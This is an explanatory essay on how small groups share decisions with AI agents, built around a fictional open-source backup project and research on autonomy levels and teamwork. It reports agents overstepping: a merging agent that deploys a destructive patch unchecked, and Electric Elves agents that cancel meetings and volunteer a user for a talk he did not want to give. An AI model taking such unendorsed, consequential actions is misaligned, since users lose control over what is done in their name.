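# Shared decision-making between people and AI agents in small groups

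## What a human-agent team is and which decisions it shares

A human-agent team consists of one or more people and one or more AI agents that hold different roles and depend on each other to reach a shared goal. Much of the research on such teams comes from military and industrial settings, where a chain of command determines who decides. Volunteer software projects, clinical teams, research labs and cooperatives now work with agents too, and many of these groups make decisions together. Their members have to agree on what their agents may do, which roles people and agents hold, and who is accountable when something goes wrong.

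Researchers disagree about what an agent is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines one broadly as a software system, built around one or more AI models, that acts in an environment. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of thirty widely used systems, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied four tests rather than choosing among existing definitions. A system had to work with little supervision, pursue a high-level goal through several steps (in practice, at least three uses of a tool on its own), change its surroundings as well as converse, and handle tasks that nobody had fully specified. For a group deciding what to permit, the ability to change things matters most, and Staufer and colleagues took it to require write access to a computer. A language model that tells a programmer what is wrong with some code is an adviser, but it becomes an agent when it is given permission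 to change the code. A narrow program that only changes code would fail the index's test of generality, but a group has the same reason to treat it as an agent because it can do as much damage to a project as a general one.

A principal is a person or organization that an agent acts for and answers to. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from third parties, for whom Claude should consider only their interests. When a nurse asks an agent to sort patient records, the nurse is a principal and the patients are usually third parties. Anthropic counts itself as one of Claude's principals, along with the developers who build on its platform and the people who use what they build, so a group that works with Claude is never its only principal.

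Most agents are designed on the assumption that one person is in charge. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, trace this to the training data and the chat format, which have a single slot for "the user". When several people write to one agent, the software typically combines their messages in that slot, with the names as plain text. Yang and colleagues instead model an agent that picks the action with the highest weighted sum of benefits to all users, within limits on who outranks whom and who may see what. Someone outside the model has to supply the weights. In one of their tests, a chief executive outranks an engineer, which gives the agent a way to resolve conflicts between them. Three volunteers of equal standing have no such ranking. They form a multi-principal setting in the strict sense, which has two or more principals, none of whom commands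 the others.

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines a human-AI team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. The committee of researchers who wrote the report took this definition from an earlier paper by Cuevas and colleagues, and wrote mainly with military operations in mind. Members of a team, unlike those of a mere group, have different roles and need each other's work. In an aircrew, for example, one member flies the plane while another navigates, and the pilot may also be in command. A soldier's map and helmet improve the soldier's performance but are not members of the team. People who report separately to the same officer and get separate orders are not a team either. By this standard, three doctors who each ask a chatbot for a second opinion are closer to the soldier with the map than to a team.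 The committee did not require members to have equal standing, and it treated who controls whom as a separate question from who belongs to the team.

A small collective is a group of roughly three to twenty people who know each other, decide together and have no separate compliance staff. Being small makes some things easier, such as agreeing on rules. In *Governing the Commons*, a study of how farmers, herders and fishers manage shared resources, the political economist Ostrom (1990) notes that people may make their rules in a local coffeehouse or at a co-op meeting. Three people can do it in one phone call. But a small group has few people available to check work. A company can send a risky change to a security specialist and a second reviewer, then have an auditor read the logs later. In a group of three, if one member wrote the change and another is away, only one person remains to check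 it, and that person may know little about the part in question. Whoever set up the agent is probably also the only one who reads its logs.

### A backup program with three maintainers

In a fictional example, Ruta, Joel and Wen maintain a free backup program that thousands of people and small offices use. As maintainers, they are allowed to change the project's shared code. Outsiders send in proposed changes, called patches, which take effect once someone merges them into the shared code.

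Two agents help the maintainers. The reviewing agent reads each patch and runs the tests. It rates a patch low-risk if the tests pass, the patch changes no more than forty lines and the agent finds no fault in it. The merging agent applies low-risk patches after twelve hours unless a maintainer objects. High-risk patches need one maintainer's approval. Joel set up both agents and maintains their settings file.

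In an ordinary week nineteen patches arrive. The reviewing agent sends back three that fail their tests and rates fourteen of the others low-risk and two high-risk. The merging agent applies the fourteen, most of them overnight. On Tuesday Ruta, annoyed by a sloppy patch, tells the reviewing agent to be stricter, and on Wednesday Joel, annoyed by its comments, tells it to raise fewer minor points. On Thursday the three talk for half an hour, accepting one of the high-risk patches and turning down the other, without mentioning the fourteen that were applied.

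The bad merge happens two weeks later. On a Friday evening, a contributor sends a thirty-eight-line patch that tidies the code for deleting old backups. The program used to keep the latest thirty copies, but the patch makes it delete every copy more than thirty days old. On a computer that makes one copy a day, the effect is nearly the same. The tests simulate such a computer, and they pass. The reviewing agent rates the patch low-risk and notifies all three maintainers. Ruta sees the message and assumes that Joel will look. Joel trusts the rating. Wen is travelling. On Saturday morning the merging agent applies the patch, and it reaches users in Sunday's release. Soon afterwards, a housing co-op reopens its office after five weeks and finds a dead disk. A volunteer fits a new one and starts the backup program, which deletes every stored copy of the co-op's accounts before anyone can restore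 them.

Each maintainer had part of the information needed to stop it. Wen had once answered an email from a user whose machine sat idle for weeks at a time. Ruta knew that the tests covered only daily use. Joel knew that he had raised the limit for a low-risk patch from ten lines to forty the month before, to shorten the queue.

Reviewing agents like this one are common. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests (patches submitted for review) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and agents alone reviewed 59% of the rest. Some of the patches with no recorded review may still have been read, since a person can read a patch without leaving a trace. In the projects where the researchers could compare the two, agent-written patches went without review somewhat less often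 than human-written ones (29% against 35%). *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports a steady fall in the share of projects that merge all their agent-written patches without review.

Agents that merge pull requests appear to be much rarer. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) counts 54 merges with an automated approver, 0.24% of all merged pull requests in its data, and a person had completed a review first in 33 of them. Most coding agents do not have merge authority by default. But the count is based on which account performed the merge, so it would miss agents working through a person's account. *Who Approved This?* (2026) documents agent sessions at a financial-technology startup issuing both approval and merge commands.

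### Three levels of decision

That Thursday, the maintainers decided on two individual actions. The forty-line limit and the twelve-hour wait belong to an automation policy, a standing rule on what agents may do, under which conditions and with whose approval. Such a policy also sets the level of automation, meaning how much of the task the group leaves to the machine. The three maintainers had never discussed who may edit the settings file or whether that person has to ask first.

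| What the group decides | In the backup project | Kind of choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single action | Does this patch go in? | Operational |
| The automation policy | Which patches may go in without a maintainer's approval? | Collective |
| The rule for changing the policy | Who may alter those conditions, and how? | Constitutional |

The names in the last column come from Ostrom's work, and *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop* (McGinnis, 2020) briefly defines them. Operational choices carry out practical decisions, collective choices make policy, and constitutional choices set the procedure for making policy. Ostrom names rules after the level of choice they govern, which is one below the level at which they are made. An automation policy governs operations, so it is a set of operational rules, although making it is a collective choice.

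Beyond software and irrigation channels, *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) applies the scheme to agents that help run buildings. The permitted temperature band is an ordinary rule. A tenant's agent has a limited power to change that rule: it may relax the band by up to one degree. A protected set of rules, with its own amendment procedure, sets how far such powers extend.

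A group that decides only about single actions sets no general rules. McGinnis lists the conditions that hold where nobody has set a rule, including that each participant can take any physically possible action. In a software project, the access settings largely determine what is possible, so the agents may do whatever those settings allow. The person who writes the settings has made the policy, even if nobody thought of it as one, and can rewrite it, as Joel did when he turned ten lines into forty.

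Ruta and Wen could still object to any patch they noticed. Ostrom describes people with no authority over the rules as stuck in a "single-tier world", where they can at best choose a strategy within bounds that others have set. Ruta and Wen could have raised the matter on any Thursday, so they were not stuck in that sense, but they would have had to know about the setting first. The forty-line limit bound them even without their knowledge. Ostrom would not call it a rule, because she reserves that word for prescriptions that most of the people affected know about.

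The three don't have to vote on every threshold. It could be sensible to leave the settings to Joel, since he understands them and the others have little time. If they agree that Joel may change the limits and must tell the others when he does, they have settled the rule for changing the policy, and they can take the power back. Agreeing on this before anything goes wrong probably helps. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* cites the economists Buchanan and Tullock, who argued that people who disagree about particular outcomes may still agree on higher-order rules while they are uncertain of their own future positions. After the bad merge, Joel's position is no longer uncertain. Ostrom adds that deeper rules are usually harder to change, which makes it easier for people to rely on them.

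Many projects have written little of this down. *Towards Automated Governance* (Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and colleagues, 2025) examined 25 of the most popular software projects and found that six stated who decides whether to accept code and how, and two described their governance in full. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) searched 22,854 popular GitHub projects and found that 26.3% had instruction files for coding agents. These files are close to a written automation policy, but they instruct the agent without restricting its access. On average, 74% of the directives gave no reason, which makes it hard for later members to tell whether a limit was deliberate.

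The text does not always come from a team member, either. In Zarzycki's census, 15.8% of the instruction sets matched the signature of a tool's automatic set-up command, and in 44 projects a web framework's development server had inserted its own block. In 41.7% of the sets, at least one recorded change carried an AI tool's mark, although the mark does not show which words the agent wrote. Both studies sampled popular projects, so the rates could be quite different for a project with three maintainers.

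### Authority, responsibility and accountability

Authority is the recognised right to make or block a decision. Those who were tasked with an outcome or who caused it are responsible for it. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences.

Software projects already divide responsibility for work and the authority to accept it among different people. *You can contribute if you* (2026) derives a framework from projects' policies on AI contributions, in which the contributor remains responsible for the submitted work and the maintainer still decides whether to accept it.

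The split goes further with an agent. The merging agent in the backup project has practical authority, because the settings let it merge and all three maintainers accept that it does, but it cannot be accountable. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) points out that agents have no legal standing to give warranties, no insurable liability, and no mechanism for remedying the harm their contributions cause. It can also be hard to find the person behind an agent. In *Who Approved This?*, a hand check of thirty approval and merge commands attributed to agent sessions confirmed all but one. This leaves little doubt that agents issued the commands, but it does not establish who decided that each command should be issued.

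In the backup project, the merging agent had the authority to apply the patch. The contributor wrote it, Joel had raised the limit that let it through, and Ruta saw the notification but did not act on it. Each is arguably partly responsible, but if none of them meets the usual conditions for responsibility, there is what philosophers call a responsibility gap. The housing co-op has written to the project's shared address to ask what happened to its accounts, and the three maintainers have never agreed who answers such messages.

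## Whether an agent can be a teammate

Several companies now sell agents as "teammates" that sit in a team's chat and take on work unprompted. Whether the word fits depends on the definition. The National Academies' definition of a team requires different roles and mutual dependence, and both agents in the backup project meet both requirements. The merging agent needs the reviewing agent's ratings, and the maintainers need both agents to get through nineteen patches a week. But in ordinary speech, a teammate is also someone who wants the same thing as the others and speaks up before letting them down. Computer scientists tried to state such conditions exactly long before language models existed.

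### What it takes to act together

In *Teamwork* (1991), Cohen and Levesque compare a convoy with ordinary traffic. Drivers in traffic coordinate well, since they all stop at the same lights, but they aren't driving together. Unlike a driver in ordinary traffic, a driver who leaves a convoy has to let the others know.

Cohen and Levesque call the state behind this a joint persistent goal. The members of a group have one if they mutually believe that they have not reached the goal and that they all want to reach it. (A belief is mutual if everyone holds it, believes that the others hold it, and so on.) Each member also stays committed until the whole group believes that it has succeeded, that it cannot succeed, or that it no longer has a reason to try. A member who privately discovers one of these things may stop working toward the goal, but must then try to tell everyone. A joint intention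 is a joint persistent goal to knowingly do something together.

In *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action*, Grosz and Kraus (1996) developed a different account, called SharedPlans, which builds collaboration out of individual intentions and shared beliefs. The members agree on a set of steps, called a recipe, and each step has a member or subgroup that intends to do it. The others intend that the step succeed, which gives them a reason to help or at least stay out of the way. A plan can be partial, with steps that nobody has taken on yet, as long as the group is committed to filling them in.

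The merging agent does only its own step, which is to check the rating and the clock. A person in the same job who noticed that a patch rewrote the deletion code would probably ask Ruta or Wen to take a look, because that person would also intend for the review to succeed. The maintainers fell short of the standard too, since none of them had taken on the step of asking what the patch would do to an idle machine.

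Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, drew on research on people who work with automation, such as pilots and soldiers. They hold that joint activity depends on a "Basic Compact", an often unspoken agreement to work together, to repair misunderstandings and to signal before dropping out. This agreement is looser than a joint intention. Drivers on a highway who each want only to get home safely can be in a compact, although Cohen and Levesque would not say they are driving together. The parties must also be able to predict and direct each other, and they need common ground, meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share.

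From this Klein and colleagues derive ten challenges. To be a team player, an agent has to:

1. enter into a Basic Compact, and signal when it can't take part fully
2. model what the others intend and are doing, including whether they are in trouble
3. be predictable, and predict what the others will do
4. accept direction
5. make its status and intentions obvious
6. interpret the others' signals
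7. negotiate goals when the situation changes
8. plan together with the others, treating every plan as tentative
9. help direct attention to what matters without flooding people with messages
10. help keep down the cost of coordinating.

"Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player' in Joint Human-Agent Activity" (2004) argued that no automation in sight could enter fully into the kind of compact that people have with each other. It suggested that future agents might be team members in the way that a young child or a novice can be. Some of the obstacles it described have since shrunk. Few agents at the time could understand much of what their operators meant. An agent built on a current language model can recognize hesitation in a comment and ask about it, though this ability is of little use if nobody has set the agent up to ask.

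### Testing the backup project's agents

Three of these requirements are fairly easy to test on an agent already at work. An agent is observable if others can see the relevant parts of what it is doing and why, predictable if they can foresee its actions well enough to rely on them, and directable if they can change its course.

The maintainers can see every rating and every merge, but the two agents are only partly observable because a "low-risk" notice leaves out what the rating is based on. If Friday's message had said that the patch changed which backups the program deletes, and that the tests covered only machines in daily use, Wen might have thought of the user whose machine sat idle for weeks. Klein and colleagues describe a similar failure in aircraft, where automation can compensate for ice on a wing without alerting the crew until it reaches its limits and the crew has to take over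 a plane already in trouble. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but they warn that such alarms typically go off too early or too late. In this case the threshold was forty lines, and the patch, at thirty-eight, fell below it.

The merging agent is very predictable. The reviewing agent is less so, since one of the three conditions is that it finds no fault, and what counts as a fault changed twice in the week when Ruta and Joel gave it opposite instructions. Wen, who heard neither instruction, had no good way to predict what it would accept. As Klein and colleagues pointed out, an agent that adapts to its users becomes harder to predict. When it has several users, each sees only part of what it is adapting to. Agents also have to predict people, but the merging agent treats twelve hours of silence as consent without estimating whether anyone is awake, at home or reading messages.

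Each of the three maintainers can direct the agents. Any maintainer can stop a merge by objecting in time, and the reviewing agent takes instructions from all three, but separately. An agent that obeys each member in turn can leave the group as a whole with little control over it, and giving individuals more ways to direct it would make this worse.

### The case against the word

In *Can Robots Be Teammates?*, Groom and Nass (2007) doubted that robots would succeed as teammates. Drawing on research about human teams, they argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), the computer scientist Shneiderman objected to using the teammate metaphor to guide design. He argued that designers should build powerful tools that people control and leave responsibility with people. The combined argument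 is roughly that the word "teammate" is misleading because teammates share goals, keep promises and bear consequences, and agents do none of these things.

The premise about goals is the most doubtful. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, treat shared goals as essential to any team and think that teams of people and AI can have them. A developer can instruct an agent to protect users' backups and program it to report when it gets stuck, which covers much of the behaviour that Cohen and Levesque ask for. Groom and Nass also expect teammates to put the group's needs before their own, but it is unclear whether an agent has needs of its own. For a maintainer, it probably matters more whether the agent still pursues the goal in a case its instructions don't cover. The merging agent fails to do this because its rule doesn't mention backups.

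Promises are a harder case for treating an agent as a teammate. Suppose Wen asks the reviewing agent to flag every change to the deletion code, and it replies that it will. If its next session starts without a record of the exchange, or if Joel switches to a different model, the reply has no effect. Wen could put the instruction in the settings file instead, and a fixed rule there might be more dependable than a busy volunteer's word, but being dependable is different from being bound by a promise. Wen has a complaint against Ruta if Ruta breaks a promise, but if the agent misses a change to the deletion code, Wen can complain only to the people who set up or maintain the agent.

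The premise about consequences seems sound. Ruta could lose her merge rights and the respect of people she has worked with for years, so she has reason to be careful. The maintainers can also take away the merging agent's access, which protects the project, but the prospect of losing it doesn't make the agent check more carefully. Lou and colleagues, who want organisations to treat AI as a genuine team member, accept that it can't be fully responsible for decisions as a human teammate can.

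Even if all three premises held, the conclusion would follow only if people who hear "teammate" expect these things of an agent. They may expect something else. Prada, Homan and van Kleef (2024) report in *Towards Sustainable Human-Agent Teams* that people tend to expect an agent to be perfect at its task and don't expect it to behave like a member of the team. Exaggerated expectations can lead people to trust an agent too much and to feel less responsible themselves. Joel's mistake looks more like expecting too much of an agent than like confusing software with a colleague.

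### Interdependence as a design standard

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, also want machines that work less like tools and more like teammates, but they focus on interdependence. In their approach, coactive design, a designer breaks the job into steps and asks who can do each one, who else could help, and what they would need to observe, predict or direct in each other. Some dependencies are required, as when the merging agent can't proceed without a rating. Others are opportunities, where one party could do a step alone but would do it better with help.

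The bad merge was a missed opportunity of this kind. The reviewing agent could rate the patch by itself, but Wen knew something that would have changed the rating. The project gave the agent no way to ask for that information and didn't prompt Wen to offer it. A designer can find and fix that problem without deciding whether the agent is Wen's teammate.

The same reasoning explains why a more independent agent can make a team worse. *Human-Agent Team Dynamics*, a review of 101 articles published between 2004 and 2021, cites a warning from Johnson and others that giving an agent more autonomy without considering how tasks depend on each other can harm team performance. If Joel gave the merging agent more freedom and changed nothing else, it would merge patches faster, and even fewer of them would benefit from Wen's knowledge.

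Interdependence is therefore enough as a standard for design. It doesn't address the premise about consequences, since a project could map every dependency correctly and still have nobody to answer the housing co-op's email. The maintainers can reasonably count the agents as team members when they plan the work, but not when they decide who is accountable. The risk is confusing the two, as Joel did when he relied on a low-risk rating as though another maintainer had signed off on the patch.

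### What an agent adds to a team's output

None of this shows whether a team does better with an agent in it. Two large experiments measured what AI adds when people work together, and only one used an agent that could act.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned people to work online with either another person or an AI agent. The latest version of the paper, from October 2026, analyses data from 2,234 participants. Each pair had forty minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, using a chat window and a shared workspace. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the software prompted it every ten seconds to act or wait. It could send messages, write and edit text, and choose or generate images. It could do everything its human partner could except submit an ad. Participants learned only afterwards whether their partner was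 a person or an agent.

People with an agent submitted 50% more ads each than people with a human partner. Two people together still produced more in total, about 7.6 ads compared with about 5.8 for a person with an agent. Both people in a human pair had to confirm each ad, while a person with an agent could submit alone, so part of the gain per person may come from needing one fewer approval. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so Ju and Aral can't say how much the agent added to what one person would have produced.

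On a seven-point scale, separate human raters scored the quality of the text from human-agent pairs 0.32 points higher and that of the images 0.14 points lower. The pairs' text also varied less from ad to ad. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, drawing 4.9 million impressions, the two groups' ads performed about equally well. Image models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the human-agent pairs' images may well no longer be weaker.

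The experiment also bears on the dispute over whether to call an agent a "teammate". In the agent condition, 94.5% of participants who answered the question recognised their partner as an AI, so people apparently need little help telling an agent from a colleague. This doesn't show whether they also know who is responsible for the agent's mistakes. People with an agent left more of the writing to their partner (58% of the text, against 50% in human pairs) and spent a smaller share of their messages on social talk. Social talk correlated with higher productivity in human pairs and with lower-rated ads in human-agent pairs.

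Despite its title, *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) tested a chat assistant based on GPT-4 that answered prompts and took no action of its own. In one-day workshops in 2024, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product problems, either alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist, and either with or without the assistant. Experts scored the quality of the proposals without knowing which group each came from.

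| Who worked on the proposal | Quality compared with one person without AI (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- |
| Two people without AI | +0.24 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 |

One person with the assistant thus did at least as well as two people without it, which is the result behind the title. For an existing group, the more relevant comparison is between pairs with and without AI. That difference was about 0.15 standard deviations and was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). With 126 pairs in one condition and 115 in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size. About 15% of proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with roughly 10% from pairs without it, but this difference could also be due to chance.

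The assistant seems to have helped people produce ideas more than choose between them. Everyone first came up with five ideas and then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37% in the groups with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this advantage small, and suggest that an assistant that tends to affirm people's ideas may dull their judgement. A project that relies on people to catch an agent's errors needs that judgement, though reviewing a patch is very different from choosing a product idea. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also cite an earlier laboratory study, *Super Mario Meets AI* (2025), in which teams did worse with an automated player even where the machine was better than people at the task.

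### Few studies look at groups

Neither of the two large experiments put three people together with an agent that acts, which is typical of research in this area. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by Hughes and Habli of 53 experiments on human-AI teaming. Nearly half studied what the reviewers call an assistant, meaning one machine that takes orders from one person. The share of experiments with only one person may be higher, because other kinds can also have a single participant.

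Studies with several people are hard to count exactly, partly because reviewers define a team as needing only one person alongside an agent. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, selected 133 empirical papers from about 6,000 search results and included pairs of one person and one agent because they see pairs as the building blocks of larger teams. *Human-Agent Team Dynamics* also includes teams with only one person. More than half of its 68 empirical papers come from the military and defence. Prada and colleagues say that experiments with more than two members and highly capable agents are "currently not common practice".

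Results from pairs may not apply to larger teams. Prada and colleagues explain that in a pair, trusting one's partner is close to trusting the partnership, but in a larger team, trust in the members can differ from trust in the team. Wen may trust both Joel and the reviewing agent and still doubt that anyone will read a notice on a Friday night. An experiment with one person can't measure that doubt. Part of the obstacle to studying larger teams is that researchers have lacked an easy way to set up live experiments in which several people and several agents talk, edit documents and take actions together, according to *Pairit* (2026), which describes a general version of the kind of platform that Ju and Aral used.

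Studies with larger groups each have a limitation. *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024) involved 435 people in 122 teams of three to five, but the teams used ChatGPT, with either one access point per team or one per member.

In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) tested an agent that could act, but the people it worked with were simulated. Across 1,482 sessions, the agent analysed archaeological data alone or with one or two simulated colleagues, all played by the same language model. One colleague was told to concentrate on the data and the other on the meaning of the question. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent scored 0.71 alone, 0.69 or 0.68 with one colleague, and 0.63 with both. The larger teams exchanged more messages and drew conclusions that the data supported less well.

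Kotalwar and colleagues then had the teams write down who knew what and decide which actions needed whose approval. This raised the three-member team's score by 0.13, putting it above the agent alone, but by no more than the standard error. The smaller teams' gains were too small to be sure of. Real colleagues might have coordinated better from the start, since the simulated ones could see only their own past actions. The pattern still fits the backup project, where the knowledge existed but nobody was responsible for passing it on.

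Qadri and colleagues studied an agent that more than twenty teams at a large technology company worked with over five months. It could file bugs, schedule meetings and step into a group chat unprompted. The researchers interviewed seventeen people from eleven of the teams but didn't measure the teams' output. Some of the co-authors had built the agent, though a separate group ran the interviews and the analysis. The agent often missed a team's unwritten conventions, which disrupted the work it was meant to support. Interviewees disagreed about what the agent was and how to treat it. They tended to feel that an agent should earn autonomy gradually, even if it is technically able to do everything from the first day.

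## Who proposes, decides, blocks and acts

Engineers and psychologists began working out how to divide tasks between people and machines long before AI agents existed. They wrote mostly for cockpits, control rooms and remote-controlled vehicles, where one operator worked with one machine. Their lists and scales are still in use, but a group of three maintainers will find gaps in all of them.

### Fitts's list

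In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that compared people and machines in eleven statements. On this list, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and erasing it, reasoning deductively (including calculation), and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the list means that designers should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to people.

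Some entries in the Fitts list are out of date, since current AI models are good at recognising patterns and can recall far more text than any person. Fitts and his co-authors wrote that they could not foresee what machines would be able to do, and they thought that cost, training and maintaining people's skills might also matter. For these reasons, *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) defends the list as a simple theory of why designers automate things, not as a method for deciding what to automate.

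Critics object that the list ignores the organisation around the machine, and tasks that people and machines do equally well or equally badly. Dekker and Woods, whom de Winter and Dodou discuss, reject the whole exercise because they think it rests on a "substitution myth", the idea that a machine can take over a person's task and leave everything else unchanged. In the backup project, once an agent read every patch, Ruta had less reason to read any of them, and a maintainer who stops reading patches gradually knows less about the code.

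The list has two further gaps when applied to a group. It doesn't distinguish between people, so it can't account for Wen knowing about idle machines when Joel didn't. It also compares abilities, which don't determine who has authority. Even if the reviewing agent judged patches better than all three maintainers, the maintainers might still want the right to refuse a patch.

### Ten levels, and then four scales

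Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, replaced the choice between person and machine with ten levels. In the wording that later became standard, they are roughly these:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
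7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

The merging agent works at level 5 for high-risk patches, which it merges only if someone approves, and at level 6 for low-risk ones, which it merges unless someone objects. Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, repeat a view from earlier research that an agent needs level 5 or 6 to count as a team member. That may be a reasonable threshold for membership, but it groups the two levels together, and the difference between them decided what happened to the co-op's accounts.

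The scale also covers only one person. At level 6, a group still has to decide whose veto counts, whether one veto is enough, and what it means when three people stay silent for different reasons, as the maintainers did before the bad merge.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four functions, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For a high-risk patch, the reviewing agent gathers and analyses almost everything, a maintainer chooses, and the merging agent carries out the choice. For a low-risk patch, all four functions are highly automated. When Joel raised the limit from ten lines to forty, the agents made the choice for many more patches, though they gathered no more information than before.

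This gives the maintainers better options than turning "the automation" up or down. They could let the agent keep reading every patch but take back the choice on some of them. Parasuraman and colleagues recommend that designers first consider how a given level of automation affects people's workload, understanding of the situation, skills, and complacency (a tendency to stop checking). Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and what happens if it makes a mistake. Judged by the consequences of a mistake, a spelling correction in the manual and a change to the deletion code should not have the same level just because both are under forty lines.

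A group with several people also has to decide who takes part in each function, and the model doesn't cover that decision. In the backup project, nobody had given Wen a part in analysing low-risk patches.

### The person's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* updates the idea for agents built on language models and names each level after the role left for the user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
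| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and leaves the planning to the user | Directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan, or takes over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Takes the lead and asks for advice and preferences | Comments, pauses the work or requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approves or refuses, and supplies things such as passwords |
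| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the logs and can use an emergency off-switch |

The level is meant to be a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can have a low level if it must ask before every step, and an agent that can only use a calculator can have a high one if it runs all day without supervision. An agent's improvement at its job therefore doesn't by itself determine how much it should do alone. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) already uses the scale to sort organisations' own agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels.

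In the table above, the "consultant" is the person, and the agent takes the lead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) shows that an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues uses the same word for an AI system that waits until a person calls on it. A policy that puts an agent "in consultant mode" could therefore mean nearly opposite things.

An approver may also approve actions without reviewing them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists this as an open problem at level 4, and notes that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something risky may be about as dangerous as one that needs none.

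In this scheme, the user is whoever makes the initial request, and may be another AI system. This definition works badly for the backup project, where the reviewing agent starts when a patch arrives and no maintainer asks for a review. On a strict reading, the reviewing agent's user that Friday was the contributor who sent the bad patch, the merging agent's user was the reviewing agent, and none of the maintainers was a user.

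All three may count as users, but they have different roles with the same agent. Joel, who edits the settings, is close to an operator. Whoever handles a high-risk patch is an approver. For low-risk patches, the maintainers are a little more than observers because they can object, but the scale has no level for a veto with a time limit. A group would do better to assign a level to each kind of decision and name the person who holds the role.

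### Electric Elves and the cost of waiting

A fixed level of autonomy also suits people badly when they are sometimes at their desks and sometimes on a train. Under adjustable autonomy, an agent hands a decision to a person, or takes it back, as the situation changes. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, 2002) tried this on their own research group at the University of Southern California, in a project called Electric Elves. Each member had an agent called Friday that tracked their location, rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and put them forward to give talks.

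Friday's hardest regular decision was whether its user would make it to a meeting on time. The user usually knew, but constant questions were a nuisance, and the other attendees might be left waiting in the meeting room until the user replied.

In the first version, Friday learned from examples. It asked users what they wanted in a given case and whether it should decide such cases alone in future. From the answers it built two decision trees, which are branching sets of rules, one for what to do and one for when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, and so did everyone in the meeting room. The researchers added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted on its own. The results included four failures:

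- One Friday cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third postponed the same meeting almost fifty times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered Tambe for a presentation that Tambe didn't want to give.

Under the backup project's rule for low-risk patches, the agent notifies someone, waits a fixed time, then acts. The weekly meeting was cancelled under the same kind of rule. Such a rule works well when the agent's judgement is nearly as good as the person's, but badly when it is much worse, because the agent makes the decision once the time runs out.

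Scerri and colleagues replaced the rule with what they call a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence with two kinds of step. The agent can give control of the decision to someone (a person, another agent or itself), usually with a time limit. It can also change the arrangements with the rest of the team, for instance by moving a deadline. A typical strategy goes like this:

1. Ask the user.
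2. Wait up to a set time for an answer.
3. If none comes, postpone the meeting by fifteen minutes, which inconveniences the others but buys time.
4. Wait again, and if there is still no answer, decide.

The agent has to plan the whole sequence in advance because the value of asking depends on what it can do if nobody replies. Planning also shows that one long postponement is better than fifty short ones.

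To compare strategies, the agent calculates the expected utility of each, meaning its average value to the team once every possible response time has been weighted by its probability:

$$EU = \int_0^\infty P(t)\,\bigl[EQ(t) - W(t)\bigr]\,dt$$

Here $P(t)$ is the probability density of a decision at time $t$ by whoever then has control, $EQ(t)$ is the expected quality of that party's decision, and $W(t)$ is what it costs the team to wait until then. Suppose the agent moves the deadline back by $D$ at time $\Delta$, at a price of $C$. For decisions after that, the bracket becomes

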